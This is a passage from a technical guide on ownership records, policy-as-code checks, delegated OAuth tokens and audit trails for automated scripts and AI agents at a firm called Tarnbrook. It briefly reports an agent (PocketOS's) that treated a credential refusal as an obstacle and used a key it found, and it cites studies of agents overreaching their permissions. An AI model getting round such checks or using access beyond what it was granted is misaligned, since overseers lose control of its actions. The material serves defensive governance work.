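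Tags and labels are short name-and-value pairs, such as "owner: platform", that people attach directly to a disk, a server or another resource. They suit Tarnbrook's disks because anyone who finds a disk also finds its label. However, the values are restricted. Backstage models its labels on those of Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, and allows values of up to 63 letters, digits, dashes, underscores and dots. An email address isn't allowed because it contains an @ sign. Kubernetes also has annotations, which accept longer text. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025) explains that Kubernetes uses labels, but not annotations, to select objects. An annotation is therefore a safer place for a link to the full ownership record.

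Correcting labels can cause an outage. *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (2024) reports on experiments that deliberately corrupted data in Kubernetes. Of those that caused critical failures, 51% had altered fields that link one object to another, including labels and "owner references". (The owner here is another object, not a person.) A script that corrects thousands of labels overnight needs an owner and a limit like any other automated actor. Changing a label can also widen permissions. Tarnbrook's cleanup script may delete only volumes labelled disposable, so anyone who can edit that label can expose a volume to deletion.

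NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which firms use to exchange security plans and audit results as structured data. OSCAL lists parties (people or organizations) separately from roles, and a "responsible party" entry connects the two. If a new lead takes over, the firm changes only that entry in the plan. OSCAL can also describe the privileges a type of user has and what the user does with them, but these descriptions are in words. A program can confirm that a description exists, but can't easily compare it with an account's permissions.

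### The cleanup script's record

None of these formats can record the whole authority boundary, so Tarnbrook defines its own record format and keeps each record in a file beside the code it describes. Ahlgren and colleagues report that Facebook did something similar, storing part of its ownership data as annotations inside the code files. This is the lead's draft for the cleanup script.

```yaml
id: volume-cleanup
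purpose: Delete storage volumes that no team needs any more
service_account: svc-volume-cleanup
owner:
  team: platform
  person: "E-1184"          # the team's lead
review_by: "2027-06-30"     # authority ends here unless renewed
limits:
  allowed:
    - volume.list on all
    - snapshot.create on disposable
    - volume.delete on disposable
  max_per_day: 5            # if more qualify, delete none
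  conditions:
    unused_days: 30
    notice_days: 7
    snapshot: complete
escalate_to: [platform-on-call, platform-lead]
can_revoke: [platform-on-call, platform-lead]
```

Each line under "allowed" pairs an action with the things it may affect, because the action alone does not show which disks are at risk.

The record identifies the lead by staff number instead of by role, so the check fails each time a lead leaves the firm. The successor then has to knowingly take on the script.

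This file does not change what the script can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out the same problem in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an AI agent. A skill's permissions field "restricts nothing", so the skill can access far more than it lists. Phone apps and browser extensions have similar lists, but the phone or browser enforces them. Someone at Tarnbrook still has to narrow the service account's permissions, and the rules below test whether they have.

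### Five rules in code

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a free policy engine. It takes structured data from another program, tests it against rules written in a language called Rego, and returns a decision. In the code below, "input" is one ownership record. "data" holds facts from elsewhere: who works at the firm, today's date, and the permissions the cloud provider reports for each service account.

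```rego
package ownership

# An owner is present.
owner_present if input.owner.person != ""

# The owner still works here.
owner_employed if data.staff[input.owner.person] == "employed"

# The review date has not passed.
review_current if input.review_by >= data.today

# The limits are stated.
limits_stated if {
    count(input.limits.allowed) > 0
    input.limits.max_per_day > 0
}

# The account can do nothing beyond those limits.
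within_limits if {
    every permission in data.granted[input.service_account] {
        permission in input.limits.allowed
    }
}

pass if {
    owner_present
    owner_employed
    review_current
    limits_stated
    within_limits
}
```

For the cleanup script, OPA looks up E-1184 in the staff data and finds a current employee. The review date is in the future and the record states limits. OPA then checks each of the service account's permissions and finds "volume.delete on all", which is not on the list, so the record fails. Once the lead narrows the account's permissions, the record passes.

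In Rego, a rule that refers to a missing field is undefined, rather than true or false, and has no effect. Tarnbrook's rules list what must be true before a record passes, so a missing field makes the record fail. A rule that lists reasons to refuse can instead let a record pass when a field is missing. *RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rule refuses any new workload without an "owner" label. If the workload has no labels at all, the rule is undefined and the workload is accepted.

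Zhang and colleagues collected 1,159 faulty Rego policies that developers later repaired. In 196 of them (17%), the fault passed OPA's basic check and appeared only in tests. A firm should therefore keep a few deliberately bad records, such as one with no owner and one with an old date, and confirm that these records still fail after every change to the rules.

One of those records should have its date in the wrong format. OPA compares these dates as text, from left to right. That works for "2027-06-30", but "30 June 2019" would count as later than any date before the year 3000, because 3 comes after 2, and the record would pass. A schema that accepts only one date format prevents this.

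Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, works differently. Its rules either permit or forbid something, and each specifies who may do what to which resource, and under which conditions. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that the engine refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding a request overrides any that permit it. This suits automated actors because every request names an action. The typical OPA access policy that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes tests the user, the device and the resource, and has no field for the action at all. (OPA can test an action too, but somebody has to write that in.)

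When a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule in the final decision, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). This is safe for a rule that permits something, because the request loses that permission. But if the rule forbids deletions, another rule may allow them. Cedar's validator finds most such errors in advance if someone runs it.

### Results for Tarnbrook's 240 actors

Before the first full run, the firm asks every current owner to write limits and choose a review date for their actors, 153 in total. The lead's record for the cleanup script is still a draft, so the script counts among the 27 actors whose owner has left. The table counts each actor under the first rule it fails.

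| Rule | Fail here | Still passing |
|---|---|---|
| An owner is present | 60 | 180 |
| The owner still works here | 27 | 153 |
| The review date has not passed | 0 | 153 |
| The limits are stated | 0 | 153 |
| The account stays within the limits | 30 | 123 |

Only 123 of the 240 actors pass, or 51%, compared with the 64% that have a current owner.

Some of the 30 failures are probably false alarms. The rule compares text exactly, so a record fails even when the account can do less than its limits allow, for example when the limits cover all disposable volumes and the account can delete only the disputes team's. Cedar has a better method. Cutler and colleagues translate two sets of policies into a logical formula, and a solver looks for an example of a request that one set allows and the other refuses. This took 75 milliseconds on average in their tests. Tarnbrook would first have to translate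 its cloud provider's permissions into Cedar, and a mistake in the translation could hide permissions that exceed the limits.

A 20% failure rate among the 153 compares well with the nearest published figure. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public programs that let AI agents work with databases. In 207 of them (81.5%), the set-up instructions called for broader access than the code appeared to use. Forty-seven called for complete control of the database, although 31 of those only read and inserted data.

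The two figures measure different things, however. Ma and colleagues compared the access with what the code does, whereas Tarnbrook compares it with what the owner wrote. An owner can copy the account's existing permissions into the record, and the record will pass. Some of the 123 may well have passed this way. The firm can look for records whose limits match the account's permissions exactly and include permissions unused in the log, though it has to search the log far enough back to include the yearly jobs.

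The last rule also can't test limits on quantity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that places an order above its spending limit with an approved supplier. The software that controls the agent's connections can't distinguish this order from one within the limit. Similarly, an account that can delete five disposable volumes can delete fifty, so enforcing a limit requires counting the deletions as they happen.

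### Where an engine can refuse a change

OPA only returns a decision, and some other software has to act on it. There are several places to put that software.

The pipeline is the easiest place to enforce the rules. Before it installs a new version of a program, it runs the rules and stops if the record fails. OPA's command-line tool has an option, "--fail", that reports an error when a result is undefined, and the pipeline can stop on that error. This works with the rules above because a failing record leaves the result undefined. But if a programmer adds the line "default pass := false", which resembles a line in OPA's own examples, a failing record produces "false" instead. The tool then reports no error, and the pipeline installs the new version despite the failing record.

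A firm can also check a change when it reaches the platform. Kubernetes can use OPA to check a new or altered object before accepting it, which catches changes that someone makes from a laptop without using the pipeline. Ma and colleagues built a check for database requests that runs on the computer sending them. It identifies the program behind each command and blocks any command that exceeds the program's limit (reading, writing or full administration). It added 28 microseconds to an average query and cut the number of queries the system could handle by 13.6%. The check can't tell one table from another, so a program with write permission could still overwrite the wrong data.

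The firm should confirm that the check is turned on, wherever it runs. Farrag and Saber found that vendors' documentation for coding agents and code platforms describes fifteen mechanisms that force a check before work proceeds, but states the default setting for only six. The firm can test the check by submitting a record that should fail, which is quicker than reading the documentation.

None of these checks would have caught the cleanup script in 2025, because nobody was installing a new version of it and its account had permission to send each deletion command. The engineer's departure changed only the personnel system. Tarnbrook therefore also runs the rules every night on all 240 actors, including those that nobody has changed.

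### Warning, blocking and emergencies

Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, describe engines that can allow a change, warn about it or deny it. They examined 399 projects to learn which tools people choose and for what purposes, and found that 29% used OPA. The study doesn't show whether warning or blocking works better, and 37% of the projects were documentation anyway, so a firm has to choose between warning and blocking largely on its own reasoning.

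If Tarnbrook blocked all 117 failing actors on the first day, it would quite possibly stop the payroll job. If it only sent warnings, people would learn to ignore them, as staff at Knight Capital ignored 97 emails on the morning of its loss. Of the 117, 87 have no current owner to receive a warning, so Tarnbrook sends those warnings to the head of engineering, who has a strong incentive to reduce that number.

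The firm introduces blocking in stages. For the first month, the rules only produce a report, and the team corrects false alarms. After that, the pipeline refuses any new actor whose record violates a rule. Existing actors get a deadline, starting with those that can delete data or change access rights.

Changes to existing actors are harder to handle. If the pipeline blocks them too, a programmer who fixes a spelling mistake in an old script must first find it an owner, and will probably leave the mistake alone. Tarnbrook lets such a change through with a warning until the deadline, unless it widens the script's permissions.

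A firm can also hold a doubtful change until a person decides, but this brings back the weaknesses of individual approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study of 113 people without professional software experience. The rules that some of them wrote for what an agent could do blocked less overreach than either approving actions as they came up or using an automatic mode. Most of these rules were "ask", and someone had approved most of the overreach that went ahead. A rule that always requires approval only postpones the decision, though engineers might write stricter rules.

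A check that can block a pipeline also needs an override. Suppose card payments stop at three in the morning, and the repair must go through a pipeline whose review date passed the day before. The engineer on call shouldn't have to wake the lead to edit a date. Tarnbrook lets the engineer override the check by entering a reason and an incident number. The override lasts four hours and applies to one pipeline. It can bypass an expired review date or a missing owner, but it never adds permissions. The system immediately notifies the lead and the head of engineering, and it records who used the override, which rule had failed and what the pipeline installed. On the next working day, the lead either corrects the pipeline's record or withdraws the change.

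Only a person can use this route, because an AI agent may treat a refusal as another obstacle to its task, as PocketOS's agent did with a credential mismatch. The route also has to work when OPA is down, because the pipeline refuses everything if it gets no answer. Tarnbrook counts the overrides each month. Two a year would be normal, but two a week would mean that a rule is wrong or that people are overriding it for convenience.

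### Records that pass and mean little

*Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) provides the best evidence on how people use ownership data. Of the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub, 675 had a code-owner file, and 30 of those files were invalid because of errors. Of the 645 valid files, 410 (64%) had a catch-all rule that gave an owner to every file without a more specific rule, and in 244 of them it was the only rule.

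A catch-all entry satisfies any test for a missing owner, but it doesn't seem to make the owner more attentive. Lulla and colleagues compared projects whose owners covered at least 90% of the files with projects where they covered at most 10%. When a change affected an owned file, an owner merged it 23% of the time in the first group and 19% in the second. Across all 844,492 pull requests in the study, including those that changed no owned file, an owner reviewed, approved or merged 19%. Ownership files do have some effect, since the named owners reviewed more after a project adopted one.

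Of the individual owners, 79% were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. Someone can answer for code without writing much of it, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but a firm that finds the same pattern should ask whether those owners could explain what the code does. At Tarnbrook, a team listed for far more actors than it has time to review is the sign of a catch-all.

Other research mostly shows how often the data is missing or old. *Quality Assessment and Improvement of Helm Charts for Kubernetes-Based Cloud Applications* (2019) found that 83% of a sample of Kubernetes software packages on GitHub named no maintainer. In *Risk Management Practices in Information Security* (2020), a small survey, 19% of the 16 organizations that documented their systems said the documentation was always up to date. These figures are old, and neither shows whether the names people did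 enter were correct. Gilat and colleagues could not test this because the organization they studied had no declared owners to compare with the ones they found.

Copied entries are easier to detect. If a dozen records have the same purpose, word for word, somebody probably copied it. A new date on a record means just as little if its owner renewed 40 records in ten minutes. Tarnbrook's report lists groups of records with identical purposes and any owner who renews more than ten records in an hour. A sudden improvement is also suspicious. If the cloud provider's export breaks and returns an empty list for every account, no account appears to exceed its limits, and all 30 failures disappear overnight.

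The rules need an owner too, since anyone who can edit them can make a failing record pass. GitHub similarly recommends that a code-owner file name an owner for itself. Only 16 of the 645 files that Lulla and colleagues studied had a specific rule for the code-owner file, although a catch-all rule or one for the surrounding folder often covers it. Tarnbrook runs its rules from a pipeline that was already among the 240 actors. It makes the security team the owner of the rules so that the platform team can't loosen one that its own scripts fail.

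## Recording who authorized each action

The rules that Tarnbrook runs every night test what its automated actors are allowed to do, but they can't show what an actor did on a particular night or who authorized it. The log of the evidence archive's deletion in 2025 was accurate, but nothing in it indicated whose decision the cleanup script was carrying out.

A system that receives a command can log only the information it has at that moment. For the log to show who acted and on whose authority, that information must arrive with the command or be stored somewhere the log can reference.

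### An identity for each running program

A service account's name in a log often doesn't identify what used the account. If five of Tarnbrook's scripts share one account, all five appear in the log under the same name. If an account relies on a fixed password or key, anyone who finds a copy, as PocketOS's agent did, can use the account too.

Workload identity is the usual remedy. The platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity and issues it a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a permanent key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a working group on workload identity called WIMSE. The group's document list, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, defines a workload as "a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose".

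Farrag and Saber describe how Cursor's cloud agents can obtain a token that expires after five minutes and that other systems can verify against keys Cursor publishes. This was the strongest identity mechanism in the documents they collected, but the token identifies the agent's run rather than a particular program. Any program on the same virtual machine that can reach the issuing service can get one. The token also accompanies only the requests the agent sends, not the code it writes.

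Tarnbrook's scheduler could give the cleanup script a new credential for each night's run, which would make each run identifiable in the log. This would not have helped much in 2025, because it would only have proved that the genuine cleanup script had deleted the archive.

### Tokens that name both the user and the software

To show authority as well as identity, most firms would start from OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without their password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller agrees once, and the calendar receives an access token to present with its requests.

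*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an extension that lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next system it calls. The standard distinguishes impersonation, where that system cannot tell the program from the user, from delegation, where the program keeps its own identity and the token names both.

Suppose a disputes analyst at Tarnbrook, staff number E-2071, asks the firm's storage agent for a bigger disk. A delegated token for that request would contain something like this:

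```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.tarnbrook.example",
  "aud": "https://storage.tarnbrook.example",
  "exp": 1794996300,
  "scope": "volume.resize",
  "sub": "E-2071",
  "act": { "sub": "storage-agent" }
}
```

The first two lines name the server that issued the token and the system that should accept it. "exp" is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970, and "scope" limits what the holder may do. The outer "sub" (subject) is the analyst, whose rights the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent. The storage system can check the rights of both before it resizes anything, and log both names. If the "act" line were missing, the log would show the analyst resizing the disk herself.

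A firm can adopt the standard and still get logs that name only the analyst. To avoid this, the agent has to present its own token along with the analyst's, because a request with only the analyst's token can produce only impersonation. Even with both, the issuing server's settings determine whether the new token names both the analyst and the agent. Another field, "may_act", can be included in a user's token to specify in advance who may act for that user.

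*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often impersonate users in ways that outside services cannot detect, for example by operating a web browser. According to *AI Identity* (2026), firms that apply OAuth 2.0 to agents unchanged end up with either impersonation or fixed keys that grant too much access.

Even a well-made token leaves two problems. First, an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the analyst's token may not cancel the agent's. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the sample tokens in the standard last a minute in one case and an hour in another. Second, nobody requests a scheduled job on the night it runs. Tarnbrook can name the platform team as the subject of the cleanup script's token, since the team owns the script, but the token cannot show that the team's lead agreed to the deletions. The firm has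 to record that agreement separately.

### When agents pass work along

If the storage agent hands part of a job to a backup agent, the new token can nest one "act" field inside another. The outer field identifies the backup agent as the current actor, and the inner field identifies the storage agent. The receiving system must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only".

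The history of names in a token is useful to an investigator if it is true. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposed set of stricter rules, allows a server that issues a new token to copy the earlier names into it without authenticating them itself. A token with three names may therefore offer firm evidence for only two. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each handover to show which server added which name. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six alternative schemes to address the same weakness, which suggests that agreement is not close.

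Even in much simpler systems, several agents may work behind an application's single registration with the login server. A log that identifies only the application can't show which agent acted. McGuinness's actor profile therefore keeps the application, the user and the acting agent in separate fields. The draft does not settle whether a given agent may act for a given user, so each firm has to decide that for itself.

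South and colleagues propose that the user sign the grant. Their design uses one token for the user, one that describes the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both and sets conditions such as an expiry time. It can also include an address where the receiving service logs what the agent does. The analyst's signature is better evidence that she granted the authority than a login server's statement that she did, though it doesn't prove she read what she signed.

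A description of the agent can matter as much as the authority granted to it. In one example, a physician's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it every record, including a video assessment, but the agent can read only text. It makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the agent's token had stated that it could read only text, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

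When agents call other agents, there is often no record of who authorized the action. *AIP* (2026) reports this gap in the two main protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. When one agent delegates a task to another, neither protocol provides a way to verify the first agent's authority, limit the second agent's or record the handover. *AIP* proposes a token tied to each call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such designs, explains that cryptography can prevent a later handover from widening the original grant. In some designs, however, an AI model chooses how wide that grant is, so an agent can receive far too much authority even when every handover is valid.

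Most of these proposals are unfinished. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) probably has the most institutional support, with authors from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. WIMSE had adopted the draft by September 2026, which means the group is working on it but does not imply approval. A separate draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), would add evidence that the user consented. Firms can use token exchange today, but the details for chains of agents will probably change.

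### What a signature on a build proves

A token identifies a program by name, but an investigator may also need to know exactly which code was running under that name. Pipelines can supply signed evidence of that.

The evidence relies on digests, which are short strings that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes its digest. With in-toto, each step of a pipeline signs a statement of what it received and produced, so a later step can detect a substituted file. SLSA is a set of requirements for trustworthy builds, such as isolating builds from one another. Sigstore provides the signatures and ties them to a named identity, so programmers don't have to guard their own keys.

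Comparing digests across Knight Capital's eight servers would have shown that one lacked the new code. Checking signatures alone would not have, because the old code on the eighth server could have had a valid signature from years before.

Farrag and Saber point out that these tools prove that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, adds that, under its specification, in-toto's scope does not include assessing whether the planned steps are sound. A firm can therefore sign every step of a process that includes no review. Tarnbrook's cleanup script would have passed all these checks on the night it deleted the archive, because nobody had tampered with the script since 2022.

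### Version labels and digests

Tarnbrook might record that "storage-agent version 12" resized a disk. That label is convenient, but someone could attach it to different software. A digest is computed from the software's contents, so it changes whenever they do. Azarang describes a system in which every digest was correct while the release name had been wrong for twelve consecutive releases. Azarang also cites *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), which found that about 41% of changes to model weights there appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

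For a ten-line script, a digest of the code is nearly enough. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its instructions, its tools, the documents it can retrieve and its settings, and people can change any of these without touching the code. On the hosting platform Vercel, for example, a deployed application cannot change, but a team-wide routing rule can switch the model that answers its requests. Only a digest of the full configuration would reveal such a change.

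Azarang uses this distinction to define when a firm is justified in moving an AI system from one environment to another, usually from testing into live use. Four conditions must hold. The last column lists ways Tarnbrook's storage agent could fail them.

| Condition | What it requires | How the storage agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact continuity | The program in use is the one the firm tested | The pipeline rebuilds the program after the tests |
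| Behavioural continuity | The model, instructions, tools and settings are also the ones it tested | Someone edits the instructions after the tests |
| Evidence continuity | The test results come from this configuration | The team reuses last month's results |
| Authority continuity | An entitled person approved this system, in this scope, after seeing the evidence | The lead approves on Monday and the tests finish on Tuesday |

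Some differences are legitimate, since a live system has to connect to a live database. Azarang therefore requires an explicit list of what must match and what may differ. Without that list, a check either raises an alarm at every move or compares nothing.

The work began with a pipeline whose automatic test could block a release but let an AI system through on fourteen records of evidence. The field that should have identified the system was empty in all fourteen, so there was no identity to compare. The pipeline's own checks missed the fault, and an outside tool found it.

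Azarang also grades how much assurance a pipeline provides, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Depth | What happens before the change | At Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The scheduler starts whatever script it holds |
| 1 | An entitled person approves | The lead clicks "approve" |
| 2 | An automatic test must pass | The tests pass, but the result doesn't identify the code |
| 3 | The test must pass and its result includes a digest | The result applies to exactly this script |
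| 4 | As at 3, and the approval refers to the same digest | The lead approves exactly this script |

The depth numbers are mainly labels. A pipeline at depth 2 is not necessarily safer than one at depth 1, because a person's approval and an automatic test protect against different mistakes. The important step is from depth 2 to depth 3, where the evidence becomes tied to a particular thing.

### What platforms record by default

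A firm that has never considered how to record who authorized each action will have only the records its platforms keep by default. To find out what those records are, Azarang read the documentation of 20 platforms that build and deploy ordinary software and 27 that run AI models or agents. Azarang counted a record as a default only if the platform made it without the customer turning on a separate feature.

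| Recorded by default | Build and deployment platforms (20) | Model and agent platforms (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the program or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a deployment, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where a build, model or configuration came from | 0 | 11 |
| Digest of an AI system's full configuration | 0 | 0 |

None of the 47 recorded an identifier based on the contents of the full configuration by default. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms gave each configuration a version number that they promise not to reuse or alter. These numbers are useful, but they differ in how much of the configuration they lock in place. Google's Vertex AI keeps unchangeable revisions that contain the addresses of stored files, so someone can replace a file without changing the revision. Dify lets customers delete old versions.

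Missing approval records are more worrying. About two-thirds of the build and deployment platforms recorded who approved a deployment, compared with fewer than a third of the platforms for models and agents. Firms that move work from a pipeline to an agent may lose a record they relied on.

The finding that no platform records the full configuration by default is probably sound, although the study is a preprint by a single author who used AI models to do the grading. A second round of grading, done without access to the first, produced the same result. The two rounds disagreed about this item on four platforms, and each time the first round's grade was higher. However, the survey covers what vendors document, not what their systems do, and it will soon be out of date. Azarang plans to repeat it by February 2027.

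Tarnbrook can write the agent's model name, instructions, tools and settings to a file and record the file's digest, but it can't take a digest of a model that runs on a vendor's computers. If the vendor changes the model and keeps its name, the file's digest will stay the same. Azarang cites *Silent Updates* (2026), which looked at nine model providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the documented one.

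### Can outsiders check the evidence?

A pipeline may be configured to produce signed evidence that nobody can find afterwards. Azarang tested this by comparing the settings of 30 public GitHub projects with the evidence they had published. Fifteen had adopted signing tools, and all fifteen were configured to produce evidence tied to a digest (depth 3).

| Result for the 15 projects with signing tools | Projects |
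|---|---|
| Delivered what their settings declared | 5 |
| Published digests, but no signed evidence that Azarang could find | 2 |
| Published only source code, so the release held no finished program to check | 7 |
| Could not be determined for another reason | 1 |

This can fairly be reported as a third of the projects or as five of the seven that Azarang could measure. The seven source-only projects may have done nothing wrong. Their finished programs go to separate package sites, which the study did not examine. The evidence may be on those sites, but nothing on the release page leads to it.

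The sample is small, and the two rounds of grading agreed on what a project had delivered in only 19 of 30 cases, though the same five projects counted as successes in both. Azarang also adopted the rule for source-only releases after the grading, when a check showed that some apparent failures were projects with nothing to measure. That correction made the projects look better, so it is unlikely to have been made to get a more dramatic result.

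The practical risk for a firm is that evidence exists but nobody can connect it to the change. Tarnbrook's security team can test for this by picking a deployment at random and trying to verify it without help from the people who built it.

### An action record for one deletion

The cleanup script now works within the lead's limits, and Tarnbrook keeps a record like this one for each volume the script deletes. The digests are shortened here.

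```yaml
action: volume.delete
target: vol-7e21
time: "2026-11-18T02:04:11Z"
result: deleted
actor:
  id: volume-cleanup
  service_account: svc-volume-cleanup
  run: volume-cleanup/2026-11-18
  code: "sha256:4be1...a07c"
authority:
  on_behalf_of: team/platform
  ownership_record: "sha256:91d3...5e2f"
  approved_by: "E-1184"          # the team's lead
  approved_at: "2026-10-02T15:20:00Z"
conditions:
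  label: disposable
  unused_days: 41
  notice_sent: "2026-11-11"
  deleted_today: 2               # the limit is 5
  snapshot: snap-5530
```

The action record identifies the ownership record, which holds the script's limits, by its digest. If it used only the name "volume-cleanup", someone reading it next year might find different limits from those that applied when the script ran. The lead's approval refers to the same digest, so if someone raises the limit from five volumes to fifty, the new version has a different digest and no approval.

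| Question | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The script's account deleted volume vol-7e21 at 2:04 a.m. | The cloud provider's log |
| Which code ran? | The version with this digest | The scheduler |
| On whose authority? | The platform team's, within limits the lead approved on 2 October | The history of the code repository |
| Did the deletion meet the conditions? | Yes, all of them | The script |
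| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until 26 February 2027, when the snapshot's 100 days end | The script and the snapshot rule |
| Did the team that used the disk read the notice? | Unknown | |
| Did the lead understand the limits? | Unknown | |

What the script itself reports is the weakest evidence in the record, because a faulty script could report 41 unused days for a disk that a server used yesterday. The security team therefore compares a sample of records with the cloud provider's data, which shows when a server last used each disk and which snapshots exist. The script can add records to the store but can't change existing ones.

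In 2025, the whole "authority" section would have been blank. A blank section is some help to an investigator, but it protects a disk only if it stops the action from going ahead. In Azarang's case, the fourteen empty fields did no good because the pipeline kept running. Tarnbrook's scheduler therefore starts the script only if it finds an approval for the current limits.

An AI agent needs a longer record. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) recommends keeping the prompts, the agent's tool use and the model version, so that a reader can trace a finished change back through the agent's steps. Treude also recommends recording separately who started the task, approved the plan, carried out the change and released it. Prompts can contain passwords and customers' details, so a firm that stores them has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

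### What vendors' terms say about the agent's work

Treude compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026, and found little to suggest that a tool's maker will take any responsibility for what the tool does. The terms typically give the user rights to the tool's output and make the user responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. They do not adjust that responsibility for how much the agent did on its own.

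Replit and Cursor require users to cover certain legal claims against those companies. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid. They also put the risk of its services' "Actions", which include manipulating software, on the user. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. A customer relying on that protection would need a record of which features were on at the time, which is another reason to record an agent's settings.

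Treude thinks this arrangement made sense when a tool suggested a few lines of code and a programmer decided whether to use them. It fits less well when an agent plans and carries out a change with little supervision. The terms also settle responsibility only between the vendor and its customer, not among the people who work for the customer.

### An approval does not show that anyone checked

Farrag and Saber examined Treude's question of how such duties relate to the records a tool leaves. They drew on 121 documents covering four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the controls on the platforms where the agents work, and the terms of seven providers. They followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running the automatic checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying.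 At each event they looked for who had authority, who acted, who had to verify the work, who bore the consequences, and what record remained.

Farrag and Saber's clearest case is Cursor, whose terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion the tool makes. Cursor also sells a product that assesses the risk of a pull request and can approve it if the risk is below a level the customer has set, unless an AI reviewer has found something that needs a person's attention. Farrag and Saber don't think the product contradicts the terms, because a customer can delegate the evaluation and remain responsible for it. But afterwards, the approval looks much the same whether a person studied the change or set a risk level months earlier and never looked at the change.

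Like Cursor, GitHub now offers AI approval of changes. On 1 September 2026, about two weeks after Farrag and Saber collected their documents, it announced that administrators could let its AI reviewer approve changes. The feature is off by default.

GitHub's documents are inconsistent in a different way. The documentation describes an agent that writes code and opens pull requests but cannot approve or merge its own. The terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate the "output" of an AI feature, and the section on AI never uses the word "agent". Farrag and Saber searched three of GitHub's contract documents for large business customers and found no express duty to check the output. General law may still impose one, and they did not collect the Microsoft terms that GitHub's contract refers to. But it is odd that the customers most likely to run many agents have the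 least explicit instructions.

The tools also credit authorship in opposite ways. Copilot's agent is listed as the author of a change, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code names the AI model as co-author of a change unless the user turns that off. It posts its code review replies under the person's account, with a label in the text. Anyone who counts agents' changes by the author field will therefore find Copilot's but may miss Claude Code's. For this reason, Tarnbrook records the acting software in a separate field.

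Across all four tools and all nine events, Farrag and Saber found no record that the user had carried out the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log comes close because it shows that someone submitted a review, but its documented fields don't distinguish an approval from a comment or include what the reviewer assessed. GitHub keeps those entries for 180 days, so they will be gone if an incident comes to light seven months after a change. A firm that expects questions from auditors or regulators should copy the entries it needs to its own store.

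The evidence on approvals before agents arrived comes from studies of code review. Farrag and Saber cite Bacchelli and Bird, who sorted 570 code-review comments at Microsoft in 2013 and found that only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. Sadowski and colleagues reported in 2018 that 70% of changes at Google went in within a day of the request for review. Many changes are small, so that speed doesn't prove carelessness. But McIntosh and colleagues found more defects after release in parts of three open-source projects where few people took part in the reviews, including parts where reviewers approved changes without discussion. Even when people gave every approval, an approval evidently meant different things in different places.

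More recently, Peralta and colleagues examined 717 human-reviewed pull requests by AI agents. Of the accepted pull requests, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Of the rejected ones, 33.1% had no visible reason for the rejection. Some of those reviewers may have read every line and written nothing, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

Farrag and Saber's paper is also a preprint, and it covers documents rather than what developers do. Its claims that something is missing need particular care. The first version made eight such claims about individual tools, and other readers who searched the same documents refuted five. The broader finding, that nothing records a completed check, is also a claim that something is missing. A second reader searched the four vendors' pages and did not refute it, but the five refuted claims are a good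 reason to treat it as tentative. A single counterexample would refute it, and a vendor could add the missing record at any time.

A firm could create such a record itself by asking each reviewer to write down what they checked. Farrag and Saber acknowledge the objection that a compulsory note shows compliance rather than judgement, and that people who already review as a ritual would soon paste in the same sentence each time. Tarnbrook asks for the note only on its 30 individual approvals a day. The note must include something specific, such as the name of the person who confirmed that a disk was no longer needed, so that the security team can call them.

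## What regulators require

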